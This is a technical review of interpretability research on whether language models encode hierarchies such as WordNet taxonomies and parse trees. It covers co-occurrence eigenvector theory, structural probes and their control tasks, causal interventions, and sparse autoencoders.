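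In this theory the tree is in the data, and gradual learning copies it into the network. How closely the copy matches depends on the size of the starting weights. Two networks that start from small random weights end up with nearly the same internal similarities between items, even though their individual units differ, whereas two that start from large weights can make identical predictions about animals and plants and still have different internal similarities.

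### From word counts to a tree of vectors

A language model learns from text and not from lists of properties, so the same explanation would need a hierarchy in the text. Nava and Wyart looked for one by counting how often nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. For words i and j, they compared the observed frequency of the pair, Pᵢⱼ, with the frequency expected by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

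Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

M is 0 if two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it cannot exceed 2. On average, it falls as d, the number of links between the words in the WordNet tree, increases:

f(d) = α e^(−βd), with α = 1.967 and β = 1.235

According to this fitted curve, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. The ratio falls to about 1.2 for words two links apart and 1.05 for words three links apart. Individual pairs vary around these averages.

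Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word from such counts. The table of M values largely determines these vectors, and word2vec approximately reproduces the table's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector describes one pattern in the table by assigning a number to every word. For example, it might assign positive numbers to plants and negative numbers to animals. Its eigenvalue measures the pattern's strength.

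Nava and Wyart proved that the eigenvectors follow the branches of the tree if M depends only on tree distance. Their main proof is for trees in which every parent has two children, and it relies on symmetry. Suppose that a pattern gives +1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other word. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so their contributions to it cancel. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2), or 1.80. The contrast between plants and animals involves more words and has a larger eigenvalue. For a seven-word tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom, the fitted curve gives these leading eigenvalues:

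- 3.47 for a pattern in which all seven words have the same sign;
- 2.71 for plants against animals;
- 1.80 for flower against tree, and also for bird against fish.

The researchers then compared this theory with real vectors. They sampled WordNet trees of 15 words with three levels of branching, using up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words. Their measure of agreement was

g(k) = (1/k) × ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

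Uₖ contains the k leading eigenvectors of the table of inner products between the real vectors, and Vₖ contains the k leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts. The term in double bars is the sum of the squared inner products between the two sets. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space, and it averages k/15 for random directions. Comparing whole spaces is necessary because when eigenvalues are equal, as with the two at 1.80, any orthonormal basis of the space their eigenvectors span is an equally valid set of eigenvectors.

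Both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above the baseline with vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. They also scored above a stricter baseline with vectors shuffled only among the 15 words of each tree. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 root words, most roots still scored above it. The results did not depend on whitening or on the exponential form of the curve.

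The word2vec result is not a fully independent test, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from the 2,048 leading eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table, without training a model. It therefore shows mainly that individual trees resemble the average decay with distance. The Gemma result is better evidence, because that model was trained to predict text, without using this table. But agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the researchers used a single word or name as the prompt. The theory does not cover how such layers develop.

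Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, with no language model, and repeated the stricter version of Park and colleagues' test of the angle between parent and child concepts. As in Gemma, the cosines were close to 0 for true parents and far from 0 for randomly chosen ones. Similarities that fall with tree distance are therefore enough to produce angles close to 90 degrees. WordNet distances are built into these vectors, so this result alone does not show that text contains a hierarchy. The evidence that similarities in text fall with tree distance comes from the Wikipedia counts.

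### The geometry can be real without a mechanism

Word2vec assigns each word a fixed vector and has no procedure for looking up a word's category or reasoning from it. If its vectors have the same hierarchical geometry as Gemma's, that geometry alone is not evidence that Gemma has such a procedure.

Nava and Wyart's result does not rule out a mechanism in Gemma either, because a model may learn an arrangement from word counts and then use it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive other arrangements from co-occurrence, including a circle for the months and a curve for historical years. They cite earlier work in which a language model used such a curve to count up and down. The vectors would be the same whether or not a model used a hierarchy in a similar way, so showing that it does requires intervening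 on the model while it runs.

Removing sentences that mention related words together from the training text may not show whether the pattern comes from a stored hierarchy. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the months still formed a circle in word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and how often they occur with each month is enough to restore the circle. If hierarchy works in the same way, deleting every sentence that mentions both dogs and mammals could leave "dog" close to "mammal".

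A more informative test would use words for which taxonomy and usage disagree. A dolphin is a mammal, but writers often mention dolphins together with fish and the sea. If Gemma's departures from the WordNet tree matched those in the word counts, the counts would be a good explanation of its geometry. If Gemma clearly grouped "dolphin" with the mammals despite the counts, its geometry would have to come from something more than counts of word pairs. That could still be a richer statistic of the text, such as how often sentences classify animals.

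### A line with the same splits as a tree

The second simple explanation is that the items do not form a tree. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network trained on items arranged in a ring or a grid also learns large-scale patterns before small-scale ones. The patterns are waves, and the network learns the lowest frequencies first. Karkada and colleagues proved a similar result for word vectors on a line, where similarity falls exponentially with distance. The first wave separates the two ends, the second separates the middle from the ends, and later waves make finer distinctions.

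An example with four points shows how easily a line can be mistaken for a tree. Neighboring points on the line are one unit apart, and the similarity between any two points is 0.5 to the power of their distance. The comparison is a two-level tree with the same similarity rule, in which the first two items are siblings and so are the last two. Siblings are one unit apart, and all other pairs are two units apart.

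| Signs across the four items | Eigenvalue on the line | Eigenvalue in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| ++++ | 2.086 | 2 |
| ++−− | 1.000 | 1 |
| +−−+ | 0.539 | 0.5 |
| +−+− | 0.375 | 0.5 |

On the line, the second pattern separates the first two points from the last two, and the later patterns separate neighbours within those pairs. A researcher who saw only the signs could reasonably describe this as a broad split followed by finer ones. The tree's fine splits are +−00 and 00+−, where 0 marks items left out of the split. They have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. Their sum is +−+− and their difference is +−−+.

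The tree and the line differ in their last two eigenvalues, which are equal only for the tree. With eight points on the line, a balanced tree could still produce the first five sign patterns, but it would make the third and fourth eigenvalues equal, and for the line they are about 1.15 and 0.78. Noise in real data also makes equal eigenvalues unequal, so a small gap is hard to interpret.

The score g(k) does not capture this clue, because it uses eigenvalues only to rank the eigenvectors. Comparing the line's two leading eigenvectors with the tree's gives a g(2) of 0.94, while random directions would average 0.5. Shuffling the vectors does not distinguish a line from a tree either, since it destroys both the order along a line and the branches of a tree. The baselines show that the positions of the words matter, but not that they form a tree.

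A line can imitate a tree only if it passes through the items in an order that keeps the tree's groups together. A single line is unlikely to do this for most of the trees that Nava and Wyart sampled, which covered many subjects. But chronological order keeps years grouped by decade and century. Karkada and colleagues found that historical years in word vectors lie along a curve, yet these years would still match the hierarchy of decades and centuries fairly well.

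Similarities across the main split can distinguish the tree from the line. In the tree, the first two items each have a similarity of 0.25 to each of the last two. On the line, the similarity is 0.5 between the second and third points but only 0.125 between the first and fourth. For years, if 1899 is closer to 1900 than 1801 is to 1999 in the network's representations, the boundary between the centuries is not a branch in the required sense.

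Even random data can have a tree-like structure. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) models data as randomly filled sites on a high-dimensional grid. Near the density at which large connected clusters first appear, loops are very rare in six or more dimensions, so the clusters branch like trees even though no taxonomy was built into the data. The model is an idealisation, but it gives another reason to check what a proposed hierarchy corresponds to.

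### How to compare a tree with its rivals

A good fit to a tree is more convincing if it has been compared fairly with the fit of other structures. When Sattath and Tversky introduced ADDTREE, their program for fitting additive trees, they compared its results with those of multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match the measured ones. They concluded that trees had some advantages for the data they tried.

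In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) tested whether such a comparison identifies the structure that generated the data. They generated distances from a flat map or a tree, added noise, and fitted both structures to each data set. The correct structure fitted better at every noise level. Neither program had a large general advantage, since the map program fitted map data about as well as the tree program fitted tree data. For n items, each structure has 2n − 3 adjustable lengths or coordinates, although the tree program also chooses among many possible branching patterns.

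Pruzansky and colleagues also found two properties of the distances that help distinguish the structures. One is skewness, meaning whether the distances cluster at the high or the low end. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, 16 of the 28 pairs are at the greatest distance and 4 are at the smallest. Among eight evenly spaced points on a line, one pair is at the greatest distance and 7 are at the smallest. The other is the share of elongated triangles, which measures how far the distances depart from an ultrametric. They then applied both programs to about twenty real data sets, and for most of these either a tree or a map clearly fitted better.

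Researchers would have to adapt this method to study networks. A network's vectors are already positions in a space, so a map with enough dimensions always fits them perfectly. The comparison is informative only if the map has few dimensions, and the result may depend on how many the researcher allows. Distances between points also tend to become similar in high dimensions, which affects skewness and the shapes of triangles.

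Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, let more structures compete. Their method considers several forms, including chains, rings, grids and trees, and searches for the best graph of each form. If D is the data, S a particular graph and F its form, the score is

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor on the right is high if neighbouring items in the graph tend to share properties. The other two express how plausible the graph and its form are before anyone sees the data. The method found a tree for 33 animals described by 102 properties. It found a chain from liberal to conservative for 13 US Supreme Court judges, based on votes in 1,596 cases, and a ring for 14 colours, based on people's similarity ratings. The tree for animals is informative because the same method found other structures in other data, whereas hierarchical clustering always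 produces a tree.

But the method is limited to the forms on its list. In *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) removed the list and allowed any graph, with a penalty for every link. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered a known tree and a known ring in all ten runs. For the colours it again found a ring. For the animals it found a tree-like core with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals, but also links between branches. For instance, it linked whales and other aquatic mammals to fish and penguins as well as to other mammals.

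These extra links bear on whether people's reasoning requires a tree. In earlier experiments, people ranked arguments such as "cows and chimps need a certain vitamin, therefore horses do". Kemp and Tenenbaum found that a tree predicted judgments about mammals better than a two-dimensional map did, but the map did better on judgments about the locations of cities. Lake and colleagues' graphs did about as well as the tree on the mammal judgments. With a strong penalty on links, the graph looked much like a tree, and its predictions correlated with people's rankings at 0.89 for conclusions about horses and 0.91 for conclusions about all mammals. With a weak penalty, the graph was hard to interpret, but the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. Lake and colleagues concluded that a tree was "sufficient, but not necessary" to explain the judgments.

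Their paper also describes an older dispute similar to the one about language models. Critics of structural forms argued that trees and chains are approximate descriptions of simpler processes and play no active part in thinking. Defenders replied that explicit structures make it easier to absorb a statement such as "a dolphin is a mammal, not a fish", which overrides many surface similarities. A network that learns only gradually from correlations has no obvious way to use such a statement immediately. This suggests testing whether one sentence about an unfamiliar animal changes many of a language model's predictions in the way a taxonomy requires.

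### Concepts with more than one parent

Classifications that cut across one another, like the shapes and expressions of the faces that Corter and Tversky used, can also be mistaken for a tree. For example, a hen, a rooster, a cow and a bull can be classified by species or by sex. Suppose two animals have a similarity of 0.5 if they share a species, 0.4 if they share a sex, and 0.2 if they share neither. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 for the contrast between species (++−−), 0.7 for the contrast between sexes (+−+−), and 0.3 for the remaining pattern (+−−+). The sign patterns are the same as for the line and the tree, although this structure is a two-by-two grid.

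Clustering these animals would give one group of chickens and one of cattle, and would lose the distinction between the sexes. The vectors can represent both distinctions, with species in one direction and sex in another. Saxe and colleagues found that networks trained on data with cross-cutting categories learn patterns that span the branches of the hierarchy.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models encode a lattice, a structure in which a concept can have several parents. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, and the set must include every object that has those attributes. If the table lists dogs as mammals and pets, wolves only as mammals, and goldfish only as pets, then the concept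 "mammal and pet" contains only dogs. Its parents are "mammal", which contains dogs and wolves, and "pet", which contains dogs and goldfish.

To find such a table in a model, Xiong estimates a direction d and a threshold τ for each attribute. An object with vector v counts as having the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. Each attribute therefore divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. One concept falls under another if it has all of the other's attributes. Real vectors rarely separate perfectly, so in practice Xiong uses a graded score.

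The experiments covered animals, plants, food, events and cognition in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong used another language model, GPT-4o, to label the objects with them. The results are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. For the attributes of animals in Gemma 7B, F1 was 83.2, compared with 45.3 for random directions. For predicting which animal concepts fall under which others in LLaMA 3.1 8B, F1 was 77.1, compared with 47.3 for random directions and 66.7 for a simpler method based on averages. The attribute directions therefore contain information about the hierarchy, at least as GPT-4o and WordNet describe it.

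These results do not show that a lattice describes the models better than a tree. Xiong's proof that the thresholds always produce a lattice holds for any table of objects and attributes, including a random one. The method therefore guarantees a lattice, just as hierarchical clustering guarantees a dendrogram. Xiong did not fit a tree for comparison, and most "is a kind of" relations in WordNet would also appear in a tree.

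Another of Xiong's tests combines two concepts to find their "meet", which should contain whatever belongs to both. Xiong's method ranked the correct WordNet answer higher than the baselines did, but the published examples are less convincing. For horse and zebra, the leading candidates include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. For dog and wolf, they include "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". The operation seems to find words similar to one of the two concepts rather than words that belong to both.

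Pairs such as "canine" and "domestic animal" would make a better test, because both include dogs but neither falls under the other. In a tree, two concepts can share a descendant only if one falls under the other, so correct answers for these pairs would favour a lattice over a tree. The comparison would also need a penalty for complexity like the one Lake and colleagues used, because a lattice can represent every tree and so will rarely fit worse than one.

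## Can a trained probe find a tree that the model does not have?

The tests so far used the vectors unchanged or after a standard step such as whitening. A probe is more flexible because researchers train it on the correct tree, and it learns the change of coordinates that best fits the vectors to that tree. With enough dimensions, it can match any tree, even a meaningless one, so a good match on the training items is no evidence of hierarchy in the model.

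### How the structural probe reads a tree

The best-known probe of this kind looks for grammar, not taxonomy. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether language models represent parse trees, which link the words of a sentence by their grammatical relations. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". One link joins "chef" to "was", because the chef is out of food. Four links connect "was" to "store", through "chef", "ran" and "to".

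The probe is a matrix B, a table of numbers that multiplies each word's vector h. Training adjusts B until, for words i and j in the same sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The same B has to work for every sentence. To parse a new sentence, the researchers compute these squared lengths for all pairs of words and draw the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total. A second matrix, trained so that ‖Bh‖² matches each word's depth in the tree, gives the direction of each link.

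The last step produces a tree from any set of vectors. The example has 11 words, so its spanning tree has 10 links, and a tree built from random vectors would have 18% of them right on average. Linking each word to the next one gets 7 of the 10 right, because most grammatical links in this sentence join neighbours. The share of correct links therefore has to be compared with a baseline. On held-out sentences, Hewitt and Manning recovered about 82% of the links from BERT, an early language model, and 77% from an older model called ELMo, compared with about 49% from linking neighbours.

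As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, the spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so a score based on its links alone would also miss errors in the distances themselves. Every link in a parse tree has length 1, but *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) found that the average squared distance across a link ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others.

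Researchers still use the method on current models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains a probe on each layer's output and scores each grammatical relation separately. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a newer version, the Polar Probe, which predicts the type and direction of each link.

### Why a large enough probe can fit any tree

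Squared distances can copy any tree exactly. Coenen and colleagues proved that a tree with n nodes fits into n − 1 dimensions if squared distance stands for the number of links. Their construction starts at the root and takes a step of length 1 for each link, always at a right angle to every other step:

- animal = (0, 0, 0)
- mammal = (1, 0, 0)
- bird = (0, 1, 0)
- dog = (1, 0, 1)

The path from dog to bird has three links, and the squared distance between their positions is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. By Pythagoras' theorem, a path of m links gives a squared distance of m. If the branches have different lengths, the length of each step can be the square root of its branch's length, as in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016).

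Ordinary distances cannot match every tree. Suppose animal is 1 away from mammal, bird and fish, and these three are 2 away from one another. Animal must then lie halfway between mammal and bird, and also halfway between mammal and fish. This would put bird and fish at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Even a perfect structural probe would therefore not show that the ordinary distances between a model's vectors fit a tree.

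Suppose 500 nouns have vectors with 2,048 dimensions. Unless the vectors have some special arrangement, they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Some matrix B then moves every noun to its exact position in a copy of the WordNet tree, and a different B moves the same nouns to their positions in a tree that puts "toaster" under "penguin". Each matrix reproduces all 124,750 pairwise distances in its tree without error. The same is true of any set of up to 2,048 linearly independent vectors.

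Researchers often limit B to 64 rows, so the result has at most 64 dimensions. An exact copy of a tree with 500 nodes needs 499 dimensions, so this limit rules out a perfect fit but still allows a very good one. Suppose that each link gets a random direction in 64 dimensions instead of one at a right angle to all the others. Nouns one link apart still have a squared distance of exactly 1, and nouns six links apart have a squared distance of 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. The spanning tree would still recover nearly every link of the toaster tree.

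A trained probe is less likely to find a parse tree that the model does not have than a taxonomy that it does not have, because the same probe matrix B has to fit tens of thousands of parsed sentences, which contain far more words than the vectors have dimensions. A taxonomy is a single tree, and researchers often have only a few hundred words for it.

### What has to stay out of training

If the vectors of the 500 nouns were shuffled among the words, a probe could still fit all the training distances but would fail on nouns left out of training. Testing on held-out nouns can therefore distinguish a real pattern from memorisation, as testing on held-out words did for Park and colleagues' concept vectors, but the result depends on what the researchers hold out.

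Testing a probe on held-out words may be too lenient, because other forms of the same words can remain in the training set. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes for WordNet categories on two-thirds of each category's tokens and tests them on the rest. It then repeats the test with all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

Testing pairs of words creates another leak. A probe that judges whether one word names a kind of another may learn only which words tend to be the more specific member of a pair. This can improve its score without it learning any relation between the two words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an early study of such leaks in probes trained on BERT's vectors. That study warned that probe scores may be inflated and concluded that BERT's vectors do not consistently reflect the relation.

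A new word can still be easy for a probe to place if the word's siblings were in the training set. A probe trained with Tokyo labelled as Japanese can place Osaka correctly just because the two vectors are similar, which requires the vectors to form groups but not a hierarchy. Holding out all of Asia is a harder test, because the probe must apply what it learned about "is part of" from other continents.

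A probe can pass a held-out test and still recover a tree poorly. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover depth and distance in the trees behind models' solutions to school maths problems. The probes beat shuffled baselines across many layers, and probes trained on five separate subsets of the examples found broadly similar directions. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlation was 0.49 for depth but only 0.29 for distance, or about 8% of the variance in distance. The model's vectors contain some information about these trees, but this probe could not reconstruct the trees from it.

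### Random labels and the choice of probe

Words recur in ordinary text, so a grammar probe can score well on new sentences by remembering individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives their measure in its original form:

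selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose that one probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a simpler probe gets 96% and 70%. The first is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the difference between its two accuracies, is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the second. In practice, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at identifying parts of speech, and much more selective. Which layer of ELMo looked best also depended on the measure, because the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy but the second gave much higher selectivity.

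Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random labels make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table, which needs no representation. They also argued against preferring simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the vectors contain, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

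The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to "have" a tree. A powerful probe can show that the model's representations contain the information needed to work out the tree, but the original sentence contains it too, since a good parser can work out the tree from the sentence alone. A claim about the model's geometry is narrower because it requires the tree to be readable in a specific, simple way, which a complex probe cannot establish.

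Control accuracy also depends on the vectors, as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained model with one that had random weights, accuracy on the control task fell substantially. Random labels are easier to learn when the vectors clearly distinguish words. A probe with a great capacity to memorise may therefore still have low control accuracy if the vectors don't distinguish words well.

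If each noun appears once in a taxonomy, holding out nouns prevents this kind of memorisation. Random labels are still a useful check on the procedure, because a probe trained on them should score at chance on held-out nouns. If it scores higher, information has leaked from the training set into the test set.

### Invented words and untrained networks

A probe might also find the right links by using meaning instead of grammar. For example, "dog", "chased" and "ball" are related in meaning whatever the grammar of the sentence. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences that kept their grammar but replaced meaningful words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Scores fell for all three models, by an average of 15.4 percentage points for one of the probes. In most cases they stayed above the baselines,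 but by a much smaller margin. Part of the drop may come from the models, which handle unfamiliar strings of letters less well than real words. The result still suggests that some of the original score came from meaning.

Probing an untrained network tests another explanation, that the structure comes from the network's design and its input. Hewitt and Manning applied their probe to a network with random weights that mixed information from neighbouring words. The probe recovered about 60% of the links, compared with 82% for BERT. Training therefore accounts for about 22 percentage points of BERT's score, which is substantial but much less than the whole.

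Another test is to leave the network alone and randomise the probe. Coenen and colleagues did this for a probe that separates the senses of a word, such as the bark of a dog and the bark of a tree. Accuracy was 71.2% with a trained matrix that reduced BERT's vectors to 128 dimensions, and 69.6% with a random matrix of the same shape. In this case, almost all of the accuracy can't have come from training the probe.

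*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines two small language models before and after further training on text that contained a known taxonomy. Clustering the models' vectors for the items in the taxonomy did not recover the tree before this training, but afterwards it did so perfectly for one model and almost perfectly for the other. The clustering had no access to the correct tree, so the change must come from the training. This is good evidence that a language model can learn a tree from text and arrange its vectors accordingly. It does not show how closely ordinary training reproduces the tree in WordNet.

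### Random nouns in MAxBench

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on methods that find a region of a model's internal space for a whole category, such as animals. They collected the model's internal vectors when it was about to produce a word such as "lion" or "parrot", then fitted a region with up to 16 dimensions to these vectors. To test the region, they drew random points from it and blended them into the model's internal state while it answered unrelated questions. A language model rated the answers on whether they mentioned animals, read fluently and followed the instructions. A fourth score measured how many different animals and kinds of animal appeared, and the benchmark combines all four into one score between 0 and 2.

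The control was a set of everyday nouns that form no category, including "door", "rain", "king" and "bread". If the methods find real structure, these nouns should score low when the region has few dimensions and improve as it gains more, because unrelated words need more dimensions. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B showed this pattern. Some real categories scored lower than the control nouns in Gemma 3 27B and, for some methods, in Qwen 3.5 4B.

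Appapogu and colleagues suggest that those categories may have a shape that the methods cannot describe or failed to find. The control nouns may also share more structure than a random list should, because they include both "bus" and "train" and nearly all name common, concrete things. Either way, a high score in the larger Gemma model is not enough to show that the method has found a category.

Another baseline sampled points in every direction around the category's average vector instead of using the fitted directions. In Gemma 3 1B it scored 1.39, compared with 1.59 for the best fitted region, so most of the score came from the location of the category's centre. In Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 0.32 and 1.23, so the fitted directions mattered much more. The benchmark tests categories one at a time and not how they nest, but its results show that a control that works for one model may fail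 for another.

### Three ways to read the same hierarchy

Sakata and colleagues used one of the strictest splits between training and test items. Their hierarchies covered locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, and they tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They kept only items whose parent the model picked correctly in a multiple-choice question. For research topics in Llama 3.1 8B, this left 1,959 of the 4,464 lowest-level items. The results therefore concern how models represent items whose parents they can identify.

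The method starts from the model's own computation. Given "Osaka is part of", the model turns an earlier vector s for "Osaka" into a later vector o for "Japan". Sakata and colleagues measured how small changes in s affect o, averaged the results over eight examples, and obtained a linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

Running the map backwards, with an approximate inverse W†, turns a parent's vector into a direction that its children should share:

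v = W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

They identified an item's parent as the candidate whose v had the largest inner product with the item's vector. They fitted a separate map for each domain and level, so the city-to-country map was different from the country-to-region map.

The map takes the parent's vector as input, so it can handle parents that were absent from training. For locations, the researchers fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Eight examples cannot contain the answers for thousands of places on other continents, so memorisation does not explain the results.

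They compared the maps with two simpler methods. One averages the vectors of a parent's known children. The other is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates groups by the widest possible gap. It cannot predict labels that are missing from its training data, so the researchers trained it on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Read" is the share of items whose parent the method identified, and "change" is the share of cases in which shifting the model's internal state along the method's vectors made the model prefer a different parent.

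| Domain | Read: averaging | Read: classifier | Read: maps | Change: averaging | Change: classifier | Change: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

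The model is the same in every column, but the measured strength of its hierarchy varies greatly with the method. For organisations, accuracy is 0.35 with averaging and 0.93 with the maps. Organisations rank second to last among the domains with averaging, but first with the other two methods. A researcher who tried only averaging might have concluded that Llama barely represents the hierarchy of organisations.

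The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. These results come from multiple-choice prompts. When Sakata and colleagues used plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", averaging scored 0.64 for organisations instead of about 0.36, and the maps scored 0.98. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy is missing, since a different method or prompt may reveal it.

Results for parse trees also depend on how the probe is trained and scored. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser that used the same kind of matrix but a different training goal. In English, the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the tree's links than the probe did. The probe usually did better when the two were scored on how well their predicted distances matched those in the tree.

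High scores also need some caution. Sakata and colleagues chose the layers and the size of W† that scored best on the two measures they report, which may make the maps look somewhat better than they are. They also did not test the maps with randomly reassigned parents. The large number of held-out items makes chance an unlikely explanation, but that test would show how much of the accuracy comes from the procedure itself.

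Another of their comparisons has a more serious problem. They found that the sets of parent vectors had similar shapes across the five domains, differing by 1.88 on average, while the average difference between these sets and nouns from ordinary text was 4.87. But the parent vectors had passed through the inverse maps and been scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns' vectors came directly from the model. The larger difference may come from this processing rather than from hierarchy.

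### How far interventions answer the worry

A probe could find a pattern that the model never uses, so Sakata and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from its internal state at "Paris" and added the vector for "part of Germany", at every layer. They counted this as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The same method made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but did not make it call the basketball player LeBron James a tennis player.

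With the maps, success rates for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.35 to 0.67. This is much stronger evidence than reading accuracy, because changing a direction that only the probe used would rarely push the model towards a particular answer. It is also stronger than Park and colleagues' change in log odds, because here the rest of the model has to process the altered state.

The low success rates found earlier for Qwen3 14B depend partly on the prompt. For organisms, the maps changed 12% of its answers with multiple-choice prompts but 47% with plain sentences. A method that identifies more parents can also change fewer answers. For locations in the same model, with plain sentences, the maps identified 84% of the parents and changed 71% of the answers, while averaging identified only 43% of the parents but changed 79% of the answers.

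A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but using it to change the model's answers there worked much less often, and in some cases almost never. Accurate reading in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the same directions there.

Some interventions test only the probe. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports that changing selected features in Llama 3.1 reliably shifted a probe's output, while the effects in smaller models were weak or unstable. This shows which features the probe responds to, but changing them might not affect the model's own answers.

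Even a successful change of parent does not establish a hierarchy. Researchers developed this kind of linear map for facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", which involve no hierarchy. The maps show that Llama connects Osaka with Japan in a simple way that affects its answers, but they do not show that such connections form a tree. Some of the published examples do not. The predictions for "dolphin" lead correctly to cetaceans, the group that contains whales, but then to fish. The predictions for the Chinese city of Leping lead to India and then to eastern Asia.

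These inconsistencies are possible because each level has its own map and no final step forces the answers into a tree. Consistent answers are therefore informative, whereas a spanning tree algorithm returns a tree even if the model has no hierarchy. A more demanding intervention would change Osaka's country from Japan to Germany in the model's representation and then ask the model which continent Osaka is in. If the model answered "Europe", the change would have carried up to the next level, as it should if the model relies on the hierarchy.

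## Do sparse autoencoders find a hierarchy or build one?

Unlike a probe, which learns from a tree that the researcher supplies, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without a tree or labels, so any hierarchy among its features seems to come from the network. But training also rewards an SAE for describing each input with few features, which can hide a hierarchy that the network has. Several newer designs counteract this by assuming a hierarchy, which makes it harder to tell whether the network has one.

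### How an SAE describes a vector

An SAE takes a vector a from inside the network and computes an activation for each feature in its dictionary. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

z = σ(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constant shifts. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In a ReLU SAE it removes the negative ones, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

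loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum of activations, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because k limits the number of active features.

Here, a concept is a direction the network itself uses, and a feature is a unit the SAE has learned. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept.

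### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose 5% of inputs mention a dog and 20% mention some other animal. The network represents "animal" by a vector p and what "dog" adds to it by a vector c, so its vector is p + c for a dog and p for any other animal. Both p and c have length 1, and they are perpendicular.

An SAE with two features could learn the directions p and c. Dogs would activate both features, so the sum of activations would average 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. The SAE could also learn p and p + c. Dogs would then activate only the dog feature, and the average would be 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours the dictionary in which the animal feature stays off for dogs.

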